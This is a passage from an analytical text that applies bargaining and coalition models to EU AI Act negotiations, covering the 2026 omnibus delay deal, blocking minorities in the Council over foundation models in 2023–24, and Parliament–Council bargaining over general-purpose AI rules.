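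By 23 April the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). The last scheduled trilogue began on 28 April and broke down after 12 hours, at around 2 am, over the Parliament's plan to move laws between the two lists, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The Greens/EFA group accused the EPP and part of the liberal Renew group of risking the whole deal to get exemptions for industry in its press release *EPP stalls AI omnibus negotiations with far right*.

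### The deal of 7 May

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement nine days later. The table compares it with the two mandates.

| Issue | Parliament's mandate | Council's mandate | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products | Same dates | Same dates |
| AI in products under EU safety laws | Mainly the sector's own law | No broad exemption | Exemption for machinery, possible limited relief for other products |
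| "Nudifier" apps | Ban | Ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Training staff to understand AI | Companies keep a weaker duty | No binding duty on companies | Companies keep a weaker duty |

Supporters of an exemption won it for machinery but not for medical devices or toys. They also won a narrower definition of "safety component" for every sector. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Parliament had wanted existing systems to watermark AI-generated content by 2 November 2026, and the Commission by 2 February 2027. The agreed deadline was 2 December 2026.

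The machinery exemption is limited, because the Commission must add AI requirements to the separate EU regulation on machinery. These must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's and apply by 2 August 2028, the same day the Act's own duties begin for other products. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani object that workers' protection now depends on rules the Commission has yet to write. By contrast, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who believes the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU only gained time.

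Formal adoption took less than two months. Member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, and the Parliament's internal market committee approved it on 2 June. The full Parliament passed it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

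### How well the agenda-setter model explains the deal

The model must be reversed for this case because the fallback was too strict for both sides rather than too lenient. If the Proposer wants the most lenient law, the outcome is the larger of p and 2v − s.

In another example with invented numbers, the August 2026 duties are at 90, the Council's ideal point is 60 and the Parliament's is 20. If the Parliament could make a final offer, the Council would accept anything from 30 to 90, so the Parliament would choose 30. If the Council could make the final offer, it would propose its ideal of 60, and the Parliament would accept because 60 is far better for it than 90. Had the standards been ready, the fallback might have been only 70, and the Parliament could have obtained no better than 50. On these numbers, the late standards strengthened the Parliament's bargaining position only if it controlled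 the final offer.

Neither side controlled the proposal, because a trilogue has no fixed Proposer. The model therefore predicts a range of outcomes from 30 to 60. A delay with one exempt sector plausibly falls within that range, but this is only weak support for the model because many other outcomes would also fall within it.

The Council's change of position is more informative. In late April it refused any concession on industrial AI, and two weeks later it exempted machinery. A Proposer who benefits from a bad fallback should be able to extract such a concession. But the German government was also working for the exemption inside the Council, and IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* describes how hard it pushed. German pressure may explain the concession as much as the approaching deadline does.

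Bundling also seems to have mattered. Without a deal, the duties for AI in products would not have started until August 2027, so legislators could have passed the delay for stand-alone systems first and argued about machinery for another year. By keeping everything in one package, the exemption's supporters could hold up a delay that the Council needed soon. The Greens complained about roughly this. It resembles the bundling that Ali and colleagues analyse, except that the Parliament needed the delay too, and the Council's veto prevented the Parliament from dictating the result.

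The breakdown of talks on 28 April does not fit the agenda-setter model, in which the proposer knows exactly what the approver will accept and offers it, so talks never fail. Negotiators unsure of each other's limits could have walked away to see whether the other side would give in as August approached, but the public record does not establish whether they did.

The Commission's experience does not match the model either. The Commission was formally the Proposer, but the Parliament and the Council rewrote its text, dropping its flexible start date and its plan to end the registration duty.

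The final vote in the Parliament comes closer to a take-it-or-leave-it choice. Members did not vote on the amendments from the European Conservatives and Reformists, a right-wing group. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the group abstained because it thought the text did too little to simplify the Act. The text received well under the 569 votes cast for the Parliament's own mandate, but few members voted against it when the only alternative was the original August deadline.

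The behaviour of the nationalist Patriots for Europe is harder to explain. They also thought the simplification too timid, but they moved to reject the deal, even though rejection would have brought in the stricter rules they disliked. Their motion lost by 468 votes to 135. In the models, legislators usually vote as if their vote will decide the result, but legislators who know they will lose can vote for show.

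### The proposals left to the Commission

By leaving several questions to the Commission, the compromise created new agenda-setter games with a much clearer Proposer. For products that remain under the AI Act, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary law, by 2 August 2027. These will specify which of the Act's requirements it can relax because a sector's own law protects people equally well. Under the EU treaties, the Parliament can block a delegated act by a majority of all its members and the Council can do so by a qualified majority, but neither can amend it.

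The fallbacks differ between sectors. If the Parliament or the Council blocks relief for medical devices, the Act's full requirements will apply to those devices from August 2028. If either blocks the new requirements for machinery, machine makers will face only the existing machinery regulation. The model therefore implies that supporters of strict rules will accept even a fairly weak act on machinery, while supporters of lighter rules will accept even modest relief for medical devices. In both cases the Commission can write something close to what it wants.

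The problem of August 2026 could also return. Most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026, and the Commission has no power to move the new dates. If the standards are not ready by late 2027, a further delay will need another law, and its supporters will again negotiate with an unpopular fallback months away.

### Rules for general-purpose models

The omnibus left the duties of general-purpose model developers almost untouched. It did not amend the articles that define models with systemic risk and set out what their providers must do. Its one change to the chapter on general-purpose models concerns the codes of practice that developers can follow to show compliance. The Commission can no longer give a code general legal force, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

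The Commission had proposed no material change to the duties on models, but that alone cannot explain why they survived, since the Parliament and the Council added a ban on nudifier apps that the Commission had not proposed either. The fallback was also different, because the duties on models already applied and developers had a code of practice to work from. Opponents had less to bargain with because no sudden new burden was approaching.

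The new law also affects frontier developers by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. The office is also responsible for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose fines. National authorities keep control in some areas, including policing, border management and finance.

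## Coalition size and blocking minorities in the EU Council

The agenda-setter model treats the Council as a single actor, but 27 governments vote on its position, so a law's supporters must decide how many of them to win over. In 1962 the political scientist William Riker argued that coalition builders should recruit only as many members as they need to win, forming a minimal winning coalition. If the winners share a fixed prize, each extra member takes a share without adding anything, so the others gain by leaving that member out. Riker expected larger coalitions only where members are unsure how others will vote.

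Baron and Ferejohn's closed-rule model also predicts a coalition no larger than necessary, because the proposer gives a share of the benefits to only as many colleagues as the quota requires. Yet all 27 governments endorsed the AI Act in February 2024, when a qualified majority would have been enough.

### Why a larger coalition can cost less

Groseclose and Snyder's *Buying Supermajorities* (1996) showed that a bare majority can be expensive to hold together. In their model, supporters of a new law make offers to legislators first. An opponent who prefers the fallback law sees those offers and makes counter-offers. Each legislator votes for whichever side leaves her better off.

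Suppose three members are indifferent between the law and the fallback, two votes are enough to pass the law, and an opponent can spend up to W to block it. If the supporters pay only two members, the opponent can defeat the law by buying back one, so each must receive W and the total is 2W. If the supporters pay all three, the opponent has to buy back two, so each member needs only W/2 and the total falls to 1.5W.

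The same reasoning works for any number of equal votes. If a law needs m votes and its supporters hold k more than that, the opponent must buy back k + 1 members, so

cost = (m + k) × W/(k + 1).

A law needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments in the Council. Ignoring the population requirement, supporters would pay 15W to hold exactly 15 indifferent governments, but only 27W/13, or about 2.1W, to hold all 27. They should also make every coalition member equally expensive for the opponent to buy, since the opponent will target the cheapest.

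Including more members saves the supporters less when those members dislike the law, because the supporters must also compensate each of them for that dislike. Fehrler and Schneider (2019) tested this trade-off in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* with 162 students in Zurich. The students played the two buyers, and a computer cast the legislators' votes. The table shows the predictions for five situations with seven legislators, where passing the law was worth 300 points to its supporters.

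| Most the opponent would spend | Each legislator's dislike of the law | Predicted coalition | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7 | 25 |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4 | 128 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 | 109 |
| 60 | 19.5 | 6 | 238 |
| 180 | 19.5 | None, too expensive | 0 |

Students bought more votes than a bare majority required. The most common number of offers matched the prediction in every situation except the one with a cost of 238. In that situation, success was worthwhile but expensive, and about a third of the supporters offered nothing. The average number of offers differed significantly from the prediction in all five situations.

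The advantage of a large coalition depends on the opponent moving last. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman objected that nothing stops both sides from approaching legislators at the same time. Fehrler and Schneider calculate that, with three nearly indifferent legislators and a weak opponent, supporters who move at the same time as the opponent would buy all three only a quarter of the time. They would offer less than half as much in total as when the opponent moves last, and accept a small risk of losing. *Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) cites other models in which both sides can keep raising their offers, which also removes the last mover's advantage.

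The original order of moves suits EU laws fairly well because a negotiated text still needs approval from the governments and the Parliament, so opponents can attack a coalition whose concessions are already public. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found a counterexample to the 1996 paper's condition for when a minimal majority is cheapest. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and repaired the result by assuming that the winning side does not pay every member of its coalition. The three-member calculation still holds.

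In AI lawmaking, votes would mostly be bought with concessions in the text, such as exemptions, later deadlines or promises of a review. The vote-buying model implies that a law's supporters will spread small concessions widely when they face a rich opponent who can lobby late. Technology companies have the money to do this. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023), a critic of the industry, cites an estimate by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that they spent over €97 million a year lobbying EU institutions. On this reasoning, a lobby can weaken a law without winning over any government, and a large majority for it may be a sign of strong opposition.

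### Bills that mix public and private benefits

A coalition can also grow large when no one is trying to buy its members back. In Volden and Wiseman's model, a Proposer who offers only private benefits has to win votes one at a time, so she stops at a minimal winning coalition. A collective good attracts every member at once, even if the Proposer keeps part of the budget for her own district. The model predicts oversized coalitions when members care a lot about the collective good, when they are impatient, and when the legislature is large.

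Volden and Wiseman note that these conditions match the findings of an earlier study of governing coalitions in 24 parliamentary democracies between 1955 and 1998. This is only modest support, because an older vote-trading model predicts much the same pattern.

The two explanations for large coalitions imply different lobbying strategies. In the vote-buying model, a company that opposes an AI law should target the governments whose support is easiest to reverse. In Volden and Wiseman's model, a company that wants a favour should approach whoever drafts the text, since a popular law can include a few favours without losing votes. Common safety rules and a single set of requirements across the EU market could count as collective goods. But a government that thinks the rules do more harm than good would not see them that way, and would need a separate concession to support the law.

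### The double majority

Votes in the Council carry unequal weight because a qualified majority requires a minimum share of the EU population as well as a minimum number of states. Any 13 states can block a law, whatever their size. A smaller group can block it if it has at least four members and more than 35% of the population. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, if only three states vote against a law, it passes even when the other 24 hold less than 65% of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

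Researchers disagree about how much influence a heavier vote brings. Many use power indices such as the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. These indices treat coalitions as equally likely, however much their members demand. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) argue in *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting* that a proposer looks for coalition members who demand less. If members with one vote each accept 2 units while a member with two votes wants 5, the proposer gives two one-vote members 4 units in total and leaves out the two-vote member. In equilibrium, the amount demanded per vote usually evens out, and each member's expected benefit is proportional to its voting weight.

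In the original Council of six countries, a measure needed 12 of 17 votes. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one.

| | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Expected share in the bargaining model |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 0.235 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 0.118 | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Luxembourg | 0.059 | 0 | 0.048 |

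Luxembourg's single vote could never change a result, because every other country had an even number of votes and the threshold was also even. But in the bargaining model, Luxembourg makes the proposal one time in six. When it does, it gives five sevenths of the benefit to the countries whose votes it needs and keeps two sevenths, so its average share is 0.048. The smallest members can receive a larger share of the benefit than of the votes if they propose as often as large ones.

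Today's double majority counts both states and people, so a single set of weights no longer describes it, and this result applies only loosely. The point about small proposers still holds, because the Council presidency rotates equally among member states. Belgium, with 2.6% of the EU's population, held the presidency when the governments voted on the AI Act in February 2024.

### France, Germany and Italy in November 2023

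A country's influence is proportional to its voting weight only on average, over many bargains. When governments vote on a finished text, a country's weight matters only if it can help complete a blocking minority. In the last weeks of 2023, the AI Act's supporters faced the threat of a blocking minority over foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

The Spanish presidency had proposed binding duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy opposed them at a working-group meeting on 9 November, according to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023). The three governments wanted codes of conduct instead, initially without EU sanctions. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the reversal to pressure from national AI companies. Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral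 feared that the duties would put them further behind American and Chinese competitors.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) lists the population figures for 2023. Germany had 18.59% of the EU's population, France 15.16% and Italy 13.32%, or 47.07% together. They passed the 35% population threshold for a blocking minority but were one state short of the four required. The other 24 governments, representing only 52.93% of the population, could have outvoted them. Any fourth state, even Malta with 0.12%, would have completed the blocking minority.

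The vote-buying model shows how strong this position was. Suppose the other 24 governments were indifferent and the opponents of binding duties had W to spend on recruiting a fourth state. Any one of the 24 could block the law by joining them, so supporters would have had to offer each of them W, for a total of 24W. If Germany changed sides, France and Italy would have 28.48% of the EU's population and would need at least two more states with over 6.52% between them. Supporters could then protect the law by making offers in proportion to population, at a total cost of about 11W plus whatever it took to overcome Germany's own objections. Winning over one of the three large states could therefore be cheaper than guarding against every possible fourth member.

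The Spanish presidency turned to the three governments for a solution. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that at a meeting on 27 November, the presidency told the Parliament's negotiators that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Three states without a blocking minority had thus shifted the Council's position. The presidency may have expected them to find a fourth state, or been unwilling to outvote the EU's three largest economies.

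### The unanimous vote of February 2024

The December deal with the Parliament nevertheless included binding duties for general-purpose models, with extra duties for models posing systemic risk. All three governments reacted coldly, and by January Austria seemed to be the fourth state needed for a blocking minority. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* names Austria alongside them as a country with reservations.

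Austria worried about data protection and about the exceptions that let police use invasive technologies such as remote biometric identification, whereas France wanted lighter rules for models. Governments with opposite complaints can still block a law together, since they only need to withhold their votes, but they will find it harder to agree on what to demand in return for lifting the block.

The table uses the 2024 population figures from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023). The groups with Romania and Poland are hypothetical.

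| Governments withholding support | Share of population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 47.08% | No, only three states |
| France, Germany, Italy, Austria | 49.10% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria | 30.38% | No |
| France, Italy, Austria, Romania | 34.61% | No |
| France, Italy, Austria, Poland | 38.75% | Yes |

The Belgian presidency presented the final text on 24 January, and most governments initially kept their reservations because they had not had time to study it. Belgium refused to make significant changes and kept to a tight timetable despite French attempts to delay the vote. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, describes France as trying to gather enough opposition to win concessions or even reject the deal. On 30 January Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that his country would support the text. France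 followed, and the governments' ambassadors endorsed the law unanimously on 2 February.

No government cast a losing vote against the AI Act, possibly because the Council has a lasting preference for consensus. Under the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, governments agreed to keep looking for a solution acceptable to all when a member had very important interests at stake. A history of Council voting published by CVCE, an archive on European integration, describes unanimity as the standard procedure from then until 1985, even where the treaties did not require it.

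A norm of unanimity does not explain the weeks before the vote on the AI Act very well. If governments had treated unanimity as a requirement, France could have held out alone and Belgium would have had to reopen the text. Instead, France looked for allies and Belgium called the vote, so both seem to have been working out whether the critics could form a blocking minority. France changed its position after Germany did, when the remaining critics could no longer block the text.

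Domestic politics also weakened the opposition. Wissing's coalition partners did not share his objections, and he had to drop them. If the German government had stayed divided and abstained, that would have counted towards a blocking minority. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic, so it preferred to avoid a fight. In France, the economy ministry criticised the text, but the culture ministry wanted its protections for copyright holders and the interior ministry liked its exceptions for law enforcement.

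The French split matters because the ambassadors were voting on a whole law. A government could dislike the chapter on models and still prefer the full package to the fallback of having no AI Act, at least until after the European elections in June. The Belgian presidency's take-it-or-leave-it offer put governments in the position of the approver in the agenda-setter model. This is probably the best explanation for the German and French votes, though it rests on press reports of internal disagreements.

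Concessions may have helped too. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France came round after obtaining regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk and a mention of business secrecy in the preamble. Groseclose and Snyder's model gives a reason to make small concessions to a government whose vote is no longer essential. Ministers still had to adopt the law formally, and France, Italy and Austria needed only Spain or Poland to block it. But the same report describes few last-minute changes to the text, so any concessions were small. The French economy ministry said "we have been heard", but it had an obvious motive to present a retreat as a success.

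European Newsroom's *EU first in the world to tackle artificial intelligence with landmark regulation* reports that ministers gave their final approval in May, again unanimously. France had meanwhile turned to the law's implementation. The Commission still had to issue around 20 pieces of secondary legislation, and the new AI Office planned to take on many experts from national governments. By voting yes "with strict conditions", France could press for lighter treatment of model developers during implementation without having opposed the law.

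## Parliament and Council in the 2023 talks on general-purpose AI

Negotiators for the European Parliament and Council agreed the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in a trilogue from 6 to 8 December 2023, and EU governments endorsed the negotiated text in February 2024. A bargaining model that predicts such a text has to include two chambers that can each veto the other's preferred law. Political scientists have disagreed since the 1990s about which chamber gains from this arrangement.

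### The texts both chambers would accept

We can treat each chamber as a single actor with an ideal point on a line, c for the Council and p for the Parliament. The fallback law is q. If both chambers want stricter rules than the fallback but the Council wants a smaller change, then q < c < p. The Council accepts any text from q to 2c − q, just as the approver did in the agenda-setter model, and the Parliament accepts any text from q to 2p − q. A new law must lie in both ranges. As before, the fallback stays in place if it lies between the two ideal points.

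In this invented example, 0 means no duties for developers of general-purpose models and 100 means very strict duties for all of them. The fallback is no law, at 0, while the Council's ideal point is 30 and the Parliament's is 80. Both chambers prefer any law between 0 and 60 to no law. Both also prefer 30 to anything below it, so they bargain over where the law should fall between 30 and 60.

John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers will settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback:

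[u_C(x) − u_C(q)] × [u_P(x) − u_P(q)],

where u_C and u_P are the satisfaction of the Council and the Parliament. If each chamber loses one unit of satisfaction for every point of distance, a law at x in the disputed range leaves the Council 60 − x better off than no law and the Parliament x better off. The product is 900 at 30, 800 at 40 and 500 at 50, so the Nash solution is 30, which is exactly what the Council wants.

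Each chamber gains 30 units compared with having no law, though the outcome looks unfair. The Nash solution here divides the gains equally rather than setting the law at 55, halfway between the ideal points. The Parliament dislikes having no law so much that even a lenient law is a large improvement for it.

In *The Inter-Institutional Distribution of Power in EU Codecision*, Napel and Widgrén (2005) prove generally that, with satisfaction of this kind, the chamber closer to the fallback gets its ideal point whenever both want to move in the same direction. The result is less extreme if each further step away from the ideal reduces satisfaction more than the last. With losses equal to the squared distance, the law in the example would be at about 38, still much nearer to the Council. Napel and Widgrén use Nash's solution because it closely approximates the outcome when two patient sides take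 turns making offers, as in Rubinstein's cake-division model.

### The dispute over who gains

Under the ordinary legislative procedure, formerly called codecision, a conciliation committee meets if Parliament and Council still disagree after two readings. The committee, with equal delegations from both chambers, writes a joint text that each chamber must accept or reject without changes. The chambers now reach almost all deals earlier, in trilogues, but Napel and Widgrén argue that the committee still matters because neither chamber should accept less in an early deal than it expects to get from conciliation.

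*Codecision in context* (2016) lists George Tsebelis, Geoffrey Garrett and Christophe Crombez among the scholars who see a balanced two-chamber system. Tsebelis and Garrett base their argument on a reform that took effect in 1999. Before then, the Council could reaffirm its earlier position if conciliation failed. Under the reform, the proposal lapses if conciliation fails, so both chambers have the same veto. *Bicameral Conflict Resolution in the European Union* (König, Lindberg and colleagues, 2007) reports that Tsebelis and Garrett expected equally patient chambers to "split the difference". Napel and Widgrén's proof undermines that expectation when one chamber likes the fallback much better than the other does.

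Crombez also concluded that the two chambers "genuinely codecide", although in his model, as Napel and Widgrén describe it, the Parliament writes the committee's proposal. Bernard Steunenberg and Antoaneta Dimitrova instead let the Council presidency make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and found that the Council has the advantage. In the invented example, a final offer from the Parliament produces a law at 60, and one from the Council produces a law at 30. The choice of Proposer therefore largely determines which chamber appears stronger. Napel and Widgrén reject both versions because neither chamber can credibly promise to stop negotiating after one offer.

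Their own model gives neither chamber an advantage in bargaining, but the Council still does much better because of its voting rule. They drew the ideal points of 732 members of the Parliament and 25 ministers at random between 0 and 1. The Parliament decides by simple majority, so its pivot is near 0.5. At the time, the Council needed about 72% of its votes, which they simplified to 18 of 25 governments. For a move towards higher numbers, its pivot is therefore the eighth-lowest government, whose average position is about 0.31. The chamber closer to the fallback gets its way, and that is usually the Council.

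Napel and Widgrén measure a chamber's influence by how much the law moves when the chamber's ideal point shifts slightly. Under the Council's voting weights at the time, about 54% of a shift in the Council's ideal point carried over into the law, compared with about 4% of a shift in the Parliament's.

These figures assume that all 732 members form their opinions independently. When Napel and Widgrén replaced them with seven independent actors, the Parliament's figure rose to about 9% and the Council's fell to 46%. The Council's voting rule has also changed, and the threshold is now 15 of 27 governments. Ignoring the population requirement, the pivot would be the thirteenth-lowest government, with an average position of about 0.46, so the Council's built-in caution should be weaker now than in 2005.

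### Negotiators with tied hands

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a negotiator can gain from having little freedom. If she can prove that her own side will reject any offer below a certain level, the other side has to meet that level or accept no deal.

If the Parliament's negotiators in the invented example can show that members will vote down any law below 50, the range of possible deals shrinks from 30–60 to 50–60, and the Nash solution moves from 30 to 50. But if the Council presidency can also show that its governments will accept nothing above 40, no deal is possible. Such constraints can help negotiators win concessions, but they also make a breakdown more likely.

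The Council seems better placed to use this tactic. Its presidency has to assemble a qualified majority and can point to particular governments that might withhold their votes, whereas the Parliament needs only a simple majority for a first-reading deal. Choosing tougher negotiators works less well. Napel and Widgrén show that in their model the Parliament cannot gain by sending a delegation with stricter views than its own pivotal member. The delegation would still prefer a lenient law to none, and the Council would know it, whereas Schelling's negotiator gains because she cannot accept the lenient law even if she wants to.

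In a study of 73 disputes that went to conciliation between 1999 and 2002, König and colleagues found evidence that the Council benefited from divisions within the Parliament, but the Parliament did not benefit from divisions within the Council. Costello and Thomson (2011), in *The nexus of bicameralism*, found that the Parliament's choice of rapporteur, who negotiates for it, also affects its bargaining success. This is hard to explain if delegates only transmit the pivot's wishes.

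### How researchers measure positions

Testing any of these models requires knowing the actors' ideal points, which official records rarely contain. Because the Council prefers consensus, governments often vote for laws they opposed in private. Researchers therefore interview officials and other experts who followed the negotiations.

The largest collection is Decision-making in the European Union (DEU). For each proposal, experts identify the controversial issues, place every government, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale, and estimate how much each actor cares. The researchers also record where the law ended up. *A new dataset on decision-making in the European Union* (Thomson, Arregui and colleagues, 2012) covers 331 issues from 125 proposals, based on 349 interviews. The next version, *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Arregui and Perarnaud,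 2021), extends to 2019 and covers 363 issues from 141 proposals. *DEU IV* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2026) turns to the Parliament's party groups, using interviews with 119 experts on 113 issues from the 2019–2024 term, when the EU negotiated the AI Act.

*Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2025) reviews this method and points out that both the interviewer and the expert can introduce bias. Researchers check the answers against documents and other interviews, but they cannot calculate a margin of error, and confidentiality makes it difficult for others to repeat the work.

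Even a precise number in a law can be difficult to code. In 1997, EU governments argued about when a recession should excuse a country from the limit on budget deficits. Germany and the Netherlands wanted an automatic exemption only if the economy shrank by at least 2% in a year, while France, Italy and Belgium wanted to leave the decision to the Council. The final law contained the 2% figure, which favored Germany and the Netherlands, but another clause let the Council excuse milder recessions, so a careful coder would put the result near the middle of the scale.

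### The contest between models

That recession dispute is one of 35 issues in *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, which compares predictions with results in the EU's budget and economic reforms from 1997 to 2013. The scale for each issue runs from 0 (the fallback) to 100 (the most ambitious reform).

The most accurate was the compromise model, which predicts a weighted average of everybody's ideal points:

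outcome = Σ(vᵢ × sᵢ × xᵢ) / Σ(vᵢ × sᵢ),

where xᵢ is an actor's ideal point, vᵢ its voting power and sᵢ how much it cares about the issue. Procedural models instead work out which texts the rules allow and let the Commission choose among them.

| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Compromise model | 18.5 |
| Procedural model, without a fallback for each issue | 20.0 |
| Unweighted average of all positions | 20.3 |
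| Nash solution, without a fallback for each issue | 20.7 |
| Procedural model, with a fallback for each issue | 31.4 |
| Nash solution, with a fallback for each issue | 47.9 |

The unweighted average did almost as well as the compromise model, so knowing each actor's votes and priorities added little. Earlier comparisons on the larger DEU dataset produced a similar ranking. The Nash solution with a fallback, the version closest to Napel and Widgrén's, did worst because it predicted far too little change.

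This failure probably has more to do with the fallback than with bargaining. Legislators who reject one clause may lose the whole law, rather than keeping the old rule on that point and passing everything else. In some of these cases, losing the law could have endangered the euro. Failure is then much worse than the scale for a single issue implies, and when failure is very bad, the Nash solution moves towards an average of the ideal points.

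The procedural model without a fallback for each issue also did better than its average error suggests. It was closer to the result than the compromise model on 18 issues, further away on 11 and equally close on six. It tends to be either exactly right or badly wrong, since its prediction depends on the positions of a few crucial actors. The compromise model predicts an average, which hardly moves if a coder misplaces one government. The study simulated such errors by assuming that each model was true and then misclassifying some positions. The compromise model's average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.3 for the procedural model. Researchers with imperfect data could therefore reject a procedural model even if it described the process correctly.

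### The Parliament's record

In *The distribution of power among EU institutions*, Costello and Thomson (2013) use data on proposals negotiated from 1999 to 2009 to ask whether codecision made the Parliament the Council's equal. They find that the Parliament did better under codecision than under the older consultation procedure, in which it could only give an opinion, but that the Council kept some advantages over it.

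König and colleagues had found that the Parliament won most of the 73 conciliation disputes, with 18% ending in a tie. The two results are compatible if the Parliament goes to conciliation mainly over points it has a good chance of winning. Only about a quarter of codecision laws went to conciliation in those years. König and colleagues also relied on estimates from the Parliament's own rapporteurs, but those estimates closely matched the DEU figures, which came mostly from experts attached to the Council.

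The fallback matters more in their results than in the contest between models. The Parliament was more likely to win when the Council was further from the fallback, as Napel and Widgrén's theory implies. The Council did better in disputes with several dimensions. By contrast, Kardasheva argues in *Package Deals In EU Decision Making* that package deals increase the Parliament's influence. Governments get prompt legislation and control over spending, and in return the Parliament gains new powers and a say in policy areas that matter to governments.

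One of König and colleagues' cases, a 2001 dispute over ozone pollution, shows how hard it can be to say which side won. The Council got its way on how many days a year ozone could exceed the target. The Parliament kept the target itself, a 2010 deadline and a public review in 2020.

The Parliament's opening position is also negotiated. Bicchi studied this earlier negotiation in *The predictors of party group bargaining success in the European Parliament* (2026), using interviews about 31 proposals from the 2019–2024 term. The Parliament's positions tended to follow the median of the grand coalition, its large mainstream groups, rather than the median of all members. Groups were more successful when one of their members was rapporteur and, unexpectedly, less successful when they were more united.

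Groups whose views were close to the Council's also did worse. Bicchi takes this as a sign that the Parliament positions itself strategically for the trilogue. If members adopt a stricter mandate than they want in order to have something to concede, a researcher who treats the mandate as their ideal point will underestimate the Parliament's success.

### General-purpose models, from silence to two tiers

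The Commission's 2021 proposal had no duties aimed at general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, as Wang (2025) explains in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*. But a model that can write poems, screen job applicants and produce computer code has no single purpose.

The Council adopted its position in December 2022, a week after the release of ChatGPT. Its text would apply some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems that companies could use for high-risk purposes, but the Commission would decide later how to adapt them. The Parliament's political groups reached a common position on 27 April 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*, and the full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The Parliament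 went further than the Council by requiring developers of foundation models to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to register their models before release. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training.

In the autumn, the Spanish presidency of the Council offered its tiered duties as a compromise. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reports that the negotiators made progress on foundation models at a trilogue on 24 October. They hoped to finish on 6 December.

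The talks broke down on 10 November. France and Germany wanted to withdraw the approach to foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives left the meeting early, IAPP reports. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament, recalled giving the law a zero to 10% chance of passing that day. A few days later he put it at 50%. The Parliament's co-rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache said that foundation models, police use of biometric identification and the division of enforcement between national and EU authorities were "interlinked" and that negotiators had to solve all three together.

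The Commission then drafted a compromise between the Spanish tiers and the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted. The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December, reportedly with more than 23 items on the agenda, and the first session lasted 22 hours, according to Liboreiro (2023) in Euronews. By the end of that session, negotiators had a provisional deal on foundation models that was close to the Commission's compromise. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* describes the deal's main terms. Codes of conduct would supplement the binding rules instead of replacing them. Every developer would have to publish a summary of its training data. Developers of higher-risk models would also have to evaluate them, monitor systemic risks, meet cybersecurity requirements and report energy use, which the Parliament had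 asked for.

The negotiators separated the two tiers by the computing power used to train a model, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act*. The final law sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the stricter tier.

Agreeing on police powers took another day. Eunews (2023) reported after the first session that the Parliament's negotiators were under pressure to accept almost all of the Council's position on biometric surveillance. The chambers announced a deal late on 8 December. It restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people or suspects in serious crimes. On 13 March 2024 the Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

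### How the deal compares with the predictions

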